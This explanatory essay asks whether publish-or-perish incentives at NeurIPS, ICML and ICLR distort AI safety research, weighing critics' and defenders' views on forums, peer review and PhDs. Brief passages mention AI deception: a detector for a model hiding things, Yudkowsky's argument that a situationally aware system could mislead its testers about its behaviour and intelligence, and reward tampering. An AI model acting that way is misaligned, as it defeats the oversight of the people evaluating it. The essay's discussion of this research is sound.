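# Do publish-or-perish incentives at machine learning conferences distort AI safety research?

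## How machine learning conferences reward researchers

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that produced today's AI systems, and its researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences. The most important here are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Other researchers review each submission without pay, and the organisers accept roughly a quarter. AI safety research is the study of how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues unintended goals. Safety researchers publish much of their work at the same conferences.

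Some safety researchers, mostly people who work independently or write on internet forums, think the pressure to keep getting papers accepted ("publish or perish") harms safety work by pushing it toward small, quickly publishable results or toward methods that mainly make AI more capable. Many of them also advise newcomers against doing a PhD. Academics reply that peer review and university training provide rigour and research skills that the forums lack, and that forums have their own bad incentives. Both sides take the workings of the conferences for granted, so this section explains them first.

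### From idea to decision

The ICLR 2027 call for papers set deadlines of 18 September 2026 for abstracts and 25 September for full papers. Suppose a doctoral student had an idea in the spring for detecting when a language model is hiding something. She had until the last week of September to build the detector, test it, compare it with earlier detectors and describe the result in nine pages. She could add appendices of any length, but reviewers need not read them. The author guidelines allow no extensions and no edits, however small, after the deadline. If the decisive experiment needed until November, she could submit without it or wait for another conference.

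Reviewers then read the paper without seeing her name. Their reviews came out on 5 November, and she had until 18 November to answer them and revise the paper, a stage called the rebuttal. That gave her less than two weeks to run any extra experiments the reviewers wanted. Since then the reviewers have been privately discussing the paper with an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers and recommends a decision on each. Decisions are due on 16 December.

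Most submissions are not accepted. ICLR (2026) reports that its previous round had 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, so the acceptance rate among papers that stayed until a decision was about 39%. A rejected paper does not count as published, so its authors may send it elsewhere, changed or not, and the next deadline is never far off. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page gives 24 September as the day authors learned their results, one day before ICLR's deadline for full papers. A paper that NeurIPS rejected could go to ICLR the next day if its authors had registered an abstract the week before.

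Resubmitting a rejected paper makes sense because acceptance depends a good deal on luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two separate committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) uses those experiments to simulate peer review. In the simulation, a paper between the top 10% and the top 25% of submissions is accepted 51% of the time. If three conferences in a row judged such a paper independently at those odds, the probability that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.49³, or about 88%. The simulation shows why an author with a decent paper should keep submitting it, and why writing three modest papers is safer than writing one ambitious one. It defines quality as whatever reviewers tend to agree on, so it cannot show whether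 they agree on the right things.

In most sciences, researchers use conferences to discuss work that a journal will publish later. In computer science, conferences review full papers and are the final place of publication. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers often rate them as highly as journals or higher. The usual justification is speed. ICLR promises a decision less than twelve weeks after submission, while a journal may take many months and sets no deadline. Machine learning does have respected journals that accept papers all year round, and conferences now include presentations of some of those papers, but they are still few. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 journal papers for presentation this December, compared with 30,709 submissions to the conference itself.

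### What an acceptance buys

A stranger can read an acceptance on a CV in a second, but the true worth of a result may take years to show. In the meantime, publication gives institutions a signal to use when they allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power, according to a September 2026 post on submission policy by the programme chairs of ICLR. A few accepted papers often make up the bulk of a doctoral thesis. Faculty hiring committees look for them, company laboratories list them among the qualifications for research posts, and grant panels take them as evidence that an applicant produces results. These bodies choose to rely on acceptances because reading the work of two hundred applicants properly takes a lot of time, and conference reviewers have already done a version of it.

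This year, past acceptances also began to affect how many papers a researcher can submit to ICLR. Under its new rules, an author may submit only one paper on which none of the authors has ever had a paper accepted at any of 25 listed conferences and journals. Forum posts do not count as acceptances, even if they are widely read.

The expected output has risen too. In *Position*, a paper arguing that the present conference model is unsustainable, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) divided the number of AI publications in a public database by the number of AI faculty. The ratio doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year, over twice the figure for other areas of computer science. Their abstract wrongly presents this as a rate per author. A professor's total includes papers written with students, so larger research groups would raise the ratio even if no student wrote more than before.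 Chen and colleagues also describe immense pressure on doctoral students, citing 405 Reddit threads, 71% of them negative. The claim is probably true, but the threads are weak evidence for it because people with complaints are more likely to post.

Chen and colleagues make a better point about timing, which is that AI results often stay useful for less than seven months, while the conference cycle takes a year. For ICLR 2027, the final version of an accepted paper is due in mid-February, nearly five months after submission, and the conference is later still. A rejected paper has to go through another round, by which time somebody else may have published something similar and the paper may no longer be new enough to get in. Chen and colleagues discuss this lag but don't measure it. Still, it gives researchers a clear reason to prefer projects they can finish before the next deadline.

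### What reviewers score, and why they hurry

At ICLR 2026, reviewers gave each paper an overall rating and separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and stated how confident they were, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. The ICLR chairs reduce these criteria to correctness and significance. Correctness means that convincing evidence supports the main claims, which a careful outsider can check, given time. Significance means that the finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs call this judgement entirely subjective and write that research communities are defined by "their collective taste in problems and solutions". This subjectivity matters for safety research because a reviewer who works on image generation may have to decide whether a paper about deception in future AI systems is important, and the answer will depend on whether that reviewer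 already takes the problem seriously.

A reviewer will probably decide in a hurry, because submissions have grown quickly. Kim and colleagues report that ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661, from 76,159 authors, in 2026. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 this year. ICLR received 11,603 in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how far reviewers repeat one another, covers 40,559 reviewed papers from ICLR 2027, so that conference received at least twice as many submissions as the 2026 one.

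Conferences have responded to the growth in submissions by recruiting more reviewers. Figures in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) show that ICLR and NeurIPS both expanded their reviewer pools faster than submissions grew between 2024 and 2025. Experienced reviewers are harder to recruit. ICLR's chairs say the field has many more newcomers than experts, and that early-career researchers may miss common mistakes in experimental design or misjudge whether a finding is new. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. If a proper review takes two hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, reviewers spent about 184,000 hours on NeurIPS 2026, three-quarters of them on papers that the conference rejected.

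Reviewers get little for doing the job well. ICLR requires anyone on three or more submissions to review at least six papers and may reject the submissions of people who fail to finish, so the rational response is simply to finish. *Position* (Zhong, 2026), an ICML paper on giving reviewers credit, argues that people forced to review this way will do the minimum, for instance by demanding more experiments of every paper. Punishment reaches only the worst cases. In 2025, CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, rejected 19 otherwise accepted papers because their authors had neglected their reviewing. Zhong would rather reward reviewers with points. A standard review might earn one point, five would excuse a reviewer from an assignment, and a hundred would cover conference registration.

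Much of this rests on anecdote, as Zhong partly admits. In one of the paper's few survey figures, about 25% of the authors who responded in one NeurIPS 2025 track said review quality needed improvement, which is rather lower than the tone of the debate would suggest. Zhong also holds that authors face essentially no immediate penalty for submitting unready work. They face a small one at ICLR, which publishes every rejected paper with its authors' names. But the incentive argument doesn't depend on reviewers being terrible. A reviewer with two hours and no reward for using them well will find it easier to approve a paper that beats a familiar benchmark than one that frames a problem in a new way.

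Organisers know about the pressure to publish. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, though its chairs concede that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that last year. In its call for papers, ICLR also asks established researchers to submit their "slow science" instead of projects they can now finish in half the time with AI tools. The request is sensible, but ICLR does not control what hiring committees count.

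### Other places to publish, and who uses them

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on a server called arXiv, before peer review or without it. Preprints make results public within days, and ICLR permits them alongside submission, so many researchers post a preprint and also submit the paper to a conference. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026. The cap, which Avasthi (2026) describes and opposes, allows each submitter two papers a month. Avasthi also notes that in autumn 2025 arXiv began requiring prior peer review for position papers and review articles. This requirement could affect conceptual work on AI safety, which often consists of argument without experiments.

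Workshops are small one-day meetings on a single theme, attached to a conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals this year. Most workshops publish no formal proceedings, so a workshop paper can go on to a main conference later but counts for less on a CV. Journals with rolling deadlines offer an alternative to the conference calendar, but they also face a surge in submissions. In June, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) announced yearly limits on submissions per author.

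Researchers can also publish on two linked forums. LessWrong is a public discussion site on reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum, which has a more restricted membership, is for technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers can post work the day they finish it, at any length, without a benchmark or a claim to novelty. Readers vote and comment, sometimes in great detail, but nobody is required to check the work. Much foundational alignment research, meaning conceptual or theoretical work on why AI systems would or would not pursue intended goals, first appeared on these forums.

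How much conference acceptance matters to safety researchers depends on who funds them. It matters most to academics, from doctoral students to professors. Staff at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind often publish at conferences, but they can also put results on a company website, and their employer's priorities matter more to them than a reviewer's. Independent researchers and non-profit staff rely mostly on grants, often from funders who read the forums, where researchers can build a reputation without submitting to conferences. But people move between these groups, so an independent researcher who hopes for a university post or a company job next year has reason to want an acceptance now.

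The complaint about conference incentives combines three claims that people on both sides confuse. The first is that the incentives exist, which is hard to dispute when ICLR's own chairs say that publication helps to allocate jobs and money, and that even established researchers feel pressed to produce more papers than anyone can review. The second is that the incentives change which safety work people do. A professor under pressure may still study what she would have studied anyway, and many safety researchers do not depend on acceptances at all. The third is that this change makes the work worse. Deadlines and reviewers might drive someone away from an important question that has no benchmark, but they might also drive someone from a vague idea that was never going to produce anything to one that other people can check. Someone could therefore accept that conferences steer safety research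 and still think the steering improves it.

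## The case that conference incentives distort safety research

Critics who think conference incentives harm safety research usually argue that progress on safety is harder to test than progress in most of machine learning. A researcher working on image classifiers can find out within weeks whether a new method labels more pictures correctly. These critics see the central problem of AI safety as getting a future system, which may be much smarter than its makers, to pursue the goals they intended. Nobody has such a system to experiment on. Incentives that suit work on image classifiers could therefore suit safety badly, because they reward work on whichever parts of the problem researchers can finish and measure this year.

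### Projects that fit between deadlines

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, called for more academic safety research. A commenter known only as Simon wrote in the discussion below it that academics have to publish papers, so they concentrate on what they can do with current machine learning systems and neglect longer-term work with uncertain results. Simon added that they "goodhart" on subproblems that don't take long to solve, when they should be trying to understand the core difficulties. The word comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

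An example with invented numbers shows how strong the pressure to choose short projects could be. Suppose a doctoral student has 18 months and can do either a series of four-month projects, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, or one 18-month project with a 30% chance. She can expect about 1.1 papers from the short projects (4.5 × 0.25) and 0.3 from the long one. Even if the long project were certain to be accepted, it would yield only one paper. If she finishes four short projects, her chance of getting at least one accepted is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, compared with 30% for the long project.

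This sum leaves out resubmission, but including it keeps the ratio close to four to one. If she can submit each paper up to three times at the same odds, a short paper eventually gets in with probability 1 − 0.75³, about 58%, and the long one with probability 1 − 0.7³, about 66%. She can then expect 2.6 papers from the short projects and 0.66 from the long one, some of them after the 18 months are up.

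The example also leaves out the value of each paper, which matters more. If the long paper would be ten times as valuable as a short one, the long project is better for the world, even at these odds. Critics worry that it would still hurt the student's career, because a hiring committee can count papers more easily than it can judge them. The example exaggerates by making the long project all or nothing. A sensible student would publish parts of it along the way, and a professor with ten students can let one or two of them take the risk.

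The same arithmetic would push a researcher in image generation in the same direction. To conclude that it distorts safety research in particular, critics must also assume that the most important safety questions are unusually slow to answer. Simon argued for a version of this premise. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would probably be quite different from current systems. Work on aligning current systems would therefore not help much, and the field needed breakthroughs from a few exceptional people more than it needed many small advances. His argument looks weaker now than it once did, because today's most capable systems still descend from the language models that academics were able to study years ago. A milder version of the premise could still hold, since some questions about future systems may be slow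 to answer even if those systems resemble present ones.

### What reviewers can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did much to start the field, is harsher. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, he wrote that almost everybody in AI safety works on problems "on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success". He argues that the lethal problems are out of reach, and that researchers who can get funding and publications from easier work have no reason to start a harder project and fail.

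Reviewers can only reward what they can check. The student from the previous section, who wanted to detect when a language model is hiding something, needs test cases in which she already knows the truth. She might instruct a model to lie about certain facts and see whether her detector flags the lies. Reviewers can check her score on this test, but it doesn't settle what she wanted to know, which is whether the detector would catch a model that had started deceiving its makers without instruction and was good at it. If she then raises the score from 90% to 95%, she has a second paper and may be no closer to an answer. This example is made up, but Yudkowsky gives a reason to think the gap between detecting instructed lies and detecting such deception could be large. He argues that a system which understands its own situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead the people testing it,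 including about how intelligent it is.

Researchers could close the gap if somebody broke the hard problem into well-defined pieces that were still worth solving. Steven Byrnes, a former academic physicist who works on AI safety, wrote in reply to the same post as Simon that this would be great, but that wanting it isn't enough to make it happen. The field is "preparadigmatic", meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on the basic concepts or on what would count as a solution. Another commenter added that if researchers simplify the problems too much, they will mislead people into thinking alignment is easy.

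Yudkowsky bases his charge on long experience, and he neither counts nor names papers to support it. He also blames funding and the kind of person the field attracts, not just conferences, and says that the field could not recognise real progress if it occurred. If that is true, getting rid of conferences would not help much, because funders and forum readers would still have to choose between claims that they could not assess. Yudkowsky has somewhat more hope for a credible promise to pay people large sums after they have done good work. But somebody would have to decide which work was good, and he thinks that funders can't tell without his close supervision.

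### Novelty, fashion and capability

The criticism of novelty draws more on personal experience. *Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia* (Byrnes, 2024) describes novelty, trendiness and visible effort as qualities that academics mistake for merit. Byrnes calls the post a "not-terribly-informed rant", but it is better than that suggests.

As a graduate student, Byrnes wrote a careful derivation of how light bounces around in stacks of thin films, with free software to do the calculation. The physics was probably more than a century old, but the explanations he could find had typos and the existing programs had bugs. He thinks this work probably helped solar cell research far more than his official solar projects did, but he left it out of his dissertation because it wasn't new. Meanwhile, his supervisor put a fashionable class of materials under a lamp and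 found that they produced electricity, as a great many materials do under light. The effect was neither strong nor promising, but the two papers Byrnes co-authored about it had about 600 and 1,700 citations by 2024.

He also used to work out who was right in published disputes. Sometimes the original papers were correct and all the later criticisms were wrong, so he had nothing to publish. A safety researcher who spent months confirming that somebody else's method works would face the same problem, although a developer about to rely on that method would badly want to know.

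Two of Byrnes's examples come from AI safety. In 2018 the alignment researcher Abram Demski used a couple of sentences in a blog post to explain a simple idea for stopping an AI system from tampering with its own reward. A few months after Byrnes read the post, a DeepMind group published a 36-page paper that he considers basically the same idea with formal models and diagrams added. He grants that the extra pages had some value, but argues that Demski could never have published those sentences anywhere that counts on a CV, because they look too simple. The other example is a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah, Stuart Russell and colleagues that clarified a conceptual point in 22 pages. Reviewers panned it, mostly for lack of surprise and novelty. One complained that the main text contained no computational results, but didn't explain what such results would have added.

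These are real cases, but there are only two, and a critic chose them. Byrnes also blamed academic style for the length of the 2020 paper, then apologised when Shah told him that a blog post would not have been much shorter. The DeepMind paper was a preprint from a company, so if it was written to show off effort, conference reviewers were at most part of the reason. People whose jobs don't depend on conference acceptances also seem to have academic habits of mind, which makes the problem wider than conferences and harder to fix by reforming them.

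Byrnes publishes his ideas as blog posts, a choice researchers often make to save time. For some projects, getting the results into an ML conference could halve the amount of research that gets done, and the loss is greater if anticipating reviewers changes what someone chooses to study. A blog post in ordinary machine learning vocabulary takes far less time and may be as likely to reach outsiders. A preprint takes somewhat longer but gives them something to cite. People who make this argument accept that someone should explain safety research to the wider field, but they assume that safety researchers with university jobs will keep doing so because their jobs require it.

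Critics also charge that the demand for novelty at conferences turns safety research into capability research. Suppose one student finds a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it makes the model's other answers slightly worse. Another student finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. Both can fairly call their work safety research. But on the benchmarks reviewers already have, the instruction-following method will look like an improvement, while the refusal method will look like a trade-off that the student must defend. Every AI company will also want the instruction-following method. If reviewers make thousands of such decisions a year, researchers will learn to prefer safety projects that also make AI more capable.

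The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed it partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and it later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. The example shows that safety work can make AI more useful, but it provides little evidence about conferences, because many of the method's developers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, which had their own reasons to want it. This claim depends more on inference from incentives than the critics' other claims do, although researchers have since tried to test part of it by measuring how closely safety benchmark scores follow general capability.

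### Too slow for the frontier

People who study the newest models also complain that conference review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likens to three years anywhere else. ICLR's timetable of just under twelve weeks fits his estimate. Somebody who tested the latest model in September may therefore get a decision after its developer has replaced it.

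Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel that they should be acting now and can't stand around writing. He doesn't say that he feels this way himself, but it follows that a few months spent on a paper matter more the less time you think is left.

Preprints answer much of this objection. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, points out in the same article that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference, so slow review doesn't stop anybody from reading the work. It still takes up the authors' time, because they have to write for reviewers, run extra experiments during the rebuttal and perhaps repeat the process elsewhere. It also delays expert criticism until the authors have moved on and other people may have built on the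 mistake.

The complaints that conferences are too slow and too hurried concern different kinds of research. A team checking a new model for dangerous abilities wants to report within weeks. Someone trying to work out what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal may need years and have nothing that looks like a result for most of them. The conference calendar suits projects that take four to six months and stay relevant for a year, which describes a lot of useful safety research. Few researchers face both problems at once, so the two complaints together don't make the case twice as strong.

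### Why many critics advise against a PhD

Doctoral students depend on paper acceptances more than almost anyone else in the field, while they are still learning what good research looks like. Critics who accept the argument so far therefore often advise newcomers to learn research outside a PhD. Jan Wehner, who started a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and quit, gives this advice in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. His doctoral work appeared at NeurIPS and in TMLR, according to *Jan Wehner*, a profile on the site of IAPS, the research organisation he later joined, so he wasn't criticising a system that had shut him out.

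Wehner's main complaint is that when academics hear a project idea, they often first ask whether it would make a popular paper, and only later, if at all, whether it would make AI safer. Distance from AI companies makes this worse. Company staff hear immediately about new safety problems and about what evidence would persuade decision-makers. Academics, he writes, often "stare at a wall, invent a problem, convince themselves it's important" and then work on it for years. He thinks most of the resulting papers have no effect on the world, whereas company researchers can put their solutions into use directly.

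Wehner also has practical objections. Students lack the computing power for much work on the largest language models, and they can't look inside the most advanced ones because companies keep those private. When a reader asked how much computing power matters, he called it a medium-sized deal. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a bigger budget then has to like it enough to try it at scale. He regularly dropped his own ideas because he didn't think he had the computing power.

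Feedback is also slow. A PhD student works on a project for months or years before learning whether anyone will publish or use it, and may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in the area. Success then depends on peer review, which Wehner compares to a random number generator. PhD students tend to be unhappy, as Wehner was. A PhD also takes three to seven years, depending on the country, which is a long time if powerful AI may arrive sooner.

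Much of this has little to do with conferences. Without NeurIPS, doctoral students would still be short of computing power, cut off from private models and often lonely. Publish-or-perish incentives better explain the habit of asking first whether work is publishable than they explain these other problems. Wehner's account of that habit is based on what he saw in one country's system, and he warns that his advice may not apply elsewhere and asks readers not to take it as gospel.

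Wehner also grants many exceptions. Researchers doing fundamental work shouldn't expect anyone to use it soon, so its lack of immediate impact doesn't count against them. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), benchmark design and theory all need less computing power. Would-be professors need a PhD, and it adds credibility in AI governance. It may also be the best option for somebody who can't get a safety job or needs a stable visa. Such a student may increase the number of safety researchers by taking a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher. One reader advised anyone who wants to do research to take a PhD if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding available to people without a doctorate.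 Wehner thanked the reader for the counterbalance.

His most important exception is research taste, the skill of judging which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. A student with real freedom can try ideas, see some fail and gradually get better at choosing, which is hard in a job where a manager picks the projects. Gleave makes this kind of training central to his defence of the degree in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, though he concedes that some university groups put publishing above everything else.

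The strictest critics doubt that this taste is worth having. Byrnes defines good taste as the ability to find research directions that lead to successful projects. If a student thinks success means a paper that impresses reviewers, five years of practice will make her very good at finding projects that do that. On this view, the better the training works, the more harm it does. Some critics would rather build places that offer mentors and freedom without the pressure to publish, and a few think a mathematics PhD might serve better than one in machine learning. But the argument is an inference, and it assumes that taste doesn't transfer to other goals, even though a student who has watched twenty ideas fail has presumably learned something about ideas as well as about reviewers.

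A softer version of the worry appears in *How to PhD*, a guide by an MIT graduate student who works on catastrophic biological risks. It warns that academic incentives can change what people want without their noticing, and that this happens to even the best of them. It advises students to decide beforehand what they want from the degree, such as a technical skill, a network or a credential, and to resist whatever doesn't serve that. But the guide mainly describes biology, where publishing in a famous journal matters enormously. Its author had heard from friends that machine learning students also feel pressure to publish at conferences but can earn prestige in other ways, such as a widely read preprint or a major open-source contribution. If so, safety researchers in machine learning departments have more room to ignore reviewers than the warning suggests. They may still need the warning,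 since *How to do a PhD in AI Safety*, a guide for people who have already chosen the degree, lists too much deference to academic incentives among the common pitfalls.

The length of a PhD may also matter less than Wehner implies. Alex Lawsen argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that expecting AGI sooner or later should not change the decision much. Lawsen accepts that a PhD done purely to build skills looks worse if very little time remains, and that it is harder to work on the most advanced models from a university. But he considers it a clearer mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether you could go straight into the work you want to do. Wehner likewise tells students to try a job, internship or research fellowship before they commit, and to be ready to leave if the PhD turns out badly.

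## The case for peer review and academic careers

Academics who defend peer review argue that safety researchers who stay away from conferences lose readers, criticism and training that are hard to find elsewhere. These academics rarely claim that conferences have good incentives, and they complain about reviewers as much as anyone.

### Reaching people outside the field

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote a LessWrong post in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish at ML conferences. According to Transformer, they usually told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write ML papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

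The first reason is the weakest, because researchers can't know which strangers would be useful to them. Suppose somebody writes a post on the Alignment Forum about predicting how a trained model will behave in situations unlike its training. Statisticians have worked on versions of this problem for decades, and one of them might quickly spot an error. But few statisticians read the forum, and those who come across the post may be unable to tell whether it is wrong because it is too loosely tied to code or mathematics.

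Forum writers answer that they can reach outsiders in other ways, and that most conference papers get few readers too. One safety researcher who works on neuroscience writes posts for neuroscientists, emails them for comments and asks them questions about their papers. This seems to work, but it takes unusual initiative, and the researcher already had a PhD. A 23-year-old with no publications will probably get fewer replies.

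Another, more cynical explanation for staying away is that it protects researchers from competition, though this is probably unfair as an account of anyone's motives. Anybody can read a forum post for free, and people have a simpler reason to skip conferences, since writing papers and answering reviewers is tedious. But a lack of competition can do harm even if nobody wants it. If only half a dozen people understand a line of work, newcomers have to go through them, and nobody with more skill comes along to do it better or show that it was wrong. A researcher with no rivals also has less reason to write clearly or to check whether an idea is really new.

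### What reviewers would catch

Defenders of peer review say that critics who complain that writing conference papers can halve the amount of research someone does are assuming that all the lost work would have been progress. It is easy to believe you are making progress when nobody has checked your work, and reviewers might quickly find that someone else had already done it or that the argument was incomplete.

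Suppose a forum researcher produces four results a year, of which one repeats an old paper and another contains a serious mistake. If writing for reviewers halves her output but leaves her with the two sound and original results, the field loses nothing. If all four were sound and original, it loses two. These numbers are invented, and neither side has real ones. The argument depends on how much forum research would survive review, and people tend to guess in line with their opinion of the forums.

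Defenders add that researchers left to decide for themselves will publish too little, because they do the work of writing a paper while most of the benefit goes to people who can build on it. This is a good argument for writing up research properly, but a weaker one for conferences, since a clear preprint provides much of the same benefit. However, preprints attract less criticism, and people who have never written for reviewers may not have learned to write clearly.

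*The role of academia in AI Safety* claims that writing papers forces researchers to state a concrete problem and offer a concrete solution. When Simon objected that academics would goodhart on easy subproblems, the post's author agreed that some would, but thought that goodharting a bit would be better than the field's situation at the time, when it couldn't measure much progress at all.

One reader of the post suggested that the forum community should define the problems and leave academics to solve them. The suggestion was modeled on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that gave university researchers a clear target and helped start the boom in neural networks. Byrnes doubted that academics were better even at well-defined problems. He pointed to mechanistic interpretability (tracing a model's computations step by step), where people at OpenAI and Anthropic had made most of the progress.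 The author replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Both examples are fair, and they suggest that a clear problem attracts capable people wherever they work.

Academics who want more rigour also admit that computer scientists can be too dismissive of speculative work, and that machine learning reviewers often want a new algorithm when a careful study of how existing ones fail would be more useful. The damage is hard to see because nobody can point to the ideas that researchers dropped when they couldn't present them rigorously. A sensible compromise is to let people present a new idea loosely and ask for more rigour once it has a literature. For example, if researchers have argued for years about whether AI systems will be "optimizers" and still talk past one another, somebody needs to write down a definition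 or run an experiment.

### What the forums reward

The forums have no agreed standard of rigour, so researchers there can gain standing by coining a term, announcing a new research direction, using mathematics that looks impressive but proves nothing useful, or winning the approval of well-known insiders. They also benefit from being quick, because the field is growing and the first person to claim an idea gets the credit.

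Leaving conferences may not free researchers from the demand for novelty. If one researcher names a new way in which AI systems might deceive people, others will use the term, while a researcher who spends three months checking whether a failure named two years ago ever happens will probably get a few polite comments. Byrnes got roughly the same response in academia for working out that old papers were right.

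Many forum researchers believe that AI could kill everyone, which makes them less likely than most academics to publish something useless just to advance their careers. But they can still fool themselves. A group of researchers quoted in Transformer compares studies of "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) with the ape language research of fifty years ago. They warn that people who are worried about AI may read too much into signs of bad behaviour, especially when a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers.

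Social and financial ties make this worse. Many safety researchers live near each other in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, share friends and depend on the same few funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of the magazine Transformer. Alex Altair, who runs a small research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

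Some researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies language software, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so "reinvent" existing methods. Krueger has written that LessWrong members habitually endorse unsupported claims, such as the claim that AI systems will be rational agents, and that this makes established academics think the members are confident because they know so little.

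But the same story shows that academics can follow fashion too. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic researchers, wrote in 2024 about why their colleagues were also taking up mechanistic interpretability. Their reasons included students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on the subject, so researchers outside universities can evidently change direction without a reviewer telling them to. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and the forums gave people whom reviewers wouldn't take seriously a place to talk.

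Some defenders of academia say that incentives are bad everywhere. Even trading firms, which can measure their profits every day, get them wrong. One firm paid each group according to its profit divided by the risk of its strategy. The groups secretly swapped pieces of their strategies so that each looked less risky and was paid more, while the firm's total risk stayed the same.

Research is much harder to measure than trading profits. At AI companies, managers may want a flashy result, and staff may be unable to publish an awkward one. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, which affected the projects people were willing to start. Grantmakers may care more about safety than universities do, but they often see only the final write-up. If a project fails, they can't easily tell whether the problem was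 the idea or the researcher, while a doctoral supervisor who has watched the project for a year usually can.

The practical advice is to decide what you want to work on and then find a place that rewards it, even for the wrong reasons. Somebody with a new method for testing language models could do well in a university department, while somebody who wants to explain other people's ideas should probably look elsewhere. This is good advice for people who know what they want, but it is much less helpful to a new doctoral student who is still finding out.

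### The PhD as training for research leads

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan published a defence of the PhD in 2024 that mainly gives Gleave's own opinions. He thinks safety research is short of research leads, who come up with ideas, choose which ones to test and decide how to respond to the results. He thinks most people who want to become research leads should do a PhD by default, but he doesn't recommend one to most people in the field. Someone who wants to get very good at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

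The argument is that students learn faster with a supervisor's feedback than from finished projects alone. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so a student who learned only from finished projects would get about ten lessons in five years. An experienced supervisor can often see at once that an idea won't work, and explain why. If the student brings one idea a week, she gets about 250 of these judgements in five years. The comparison overstates the benefit of supervision a little, since a supervisor is only predicting the result and can make the same mistake every week. Gleave advises students to learn how several good researchers think, and expects them to end up disagreeing with their supervisors.

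Independent researchers have freedom but usually no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week. Employees of companies and non-profits may have mentors, but they mostly carry out other people's ideas. A doctoral student gets three to five years of funding and, with a relaxed supervisor, can try two or more risky research agendas. Gleave even counts publish or perish as a benefit, because it makes students good at writing and defending papers, which safety researchers need to do to persuade anyone outside their own circle.

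Gleave also accepts most of the criticisms. A PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but it does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety. Many students also waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental work. His remedy is for students to spend time with safety researchers at workshops, internships and shared offices. This is a major concession, because knowing what matters is a large part of a research lead's job. His case still holds if students can learn that part on the side while they spend years learning how to make research work.

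A reader with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience was more sceptical, and guessed that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. That is one person's guess about another field, but it is useful to ask a prospective supervisor's students how much time they spend on this.

Krueger's case for an academic career rests more on the people a professor can influence. In *AI x-risk reduction* (Krueger, 2021), he estimated that an academic can produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. If all of them trained others at the same rate, the second generation would number 100 in academia and nine in industry. But few doctoral graduates become professors, so this growth can't continue. One reader thought that good research brings in more people than mentoring does, because it gives them new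 problems to work on and students can get general training from any decent PhD programme. The same reader was more persuaded by Krueger's argument that tenured professors can criticise AI companies or call for strict regulation without worrying about their jobs.

### Do PhDs teach bad methods?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks Gleave missed the most important objection. In a comment on Gleave and colleagues' post, he wrote that many PhDs teach students bad methods of research and inference, sometimes give them reasons to commit fraud, train them to write to sound clever rather than to explain clearly, and make them possessive about ideas. He accepts that good PhDs exist, but if a student's only option is a supervisor who doesn't produce clear and honest research, he thinks almost any other job would prepare her better.

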